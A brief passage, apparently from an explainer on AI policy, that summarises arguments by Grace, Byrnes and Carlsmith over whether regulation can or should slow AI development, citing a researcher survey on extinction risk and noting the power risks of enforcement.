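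Others doubt that governments would pass strict rules. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that trying to slow AI research through regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replies that governments often restrict such technology, and that many AI researchers share the advocates' fears. In a survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%. Byrnes's objection is also weaker against a rule that only requires companies to test an agent before it runs a power grid.

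Binding limits are also risky, because whoever enforces them could gain a great deal of power, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He thinks safety research should continue alongside efforts to restrain AI, because many proposals for restraint are meant to give that research more time. Governments would also need its results to decide what to require.
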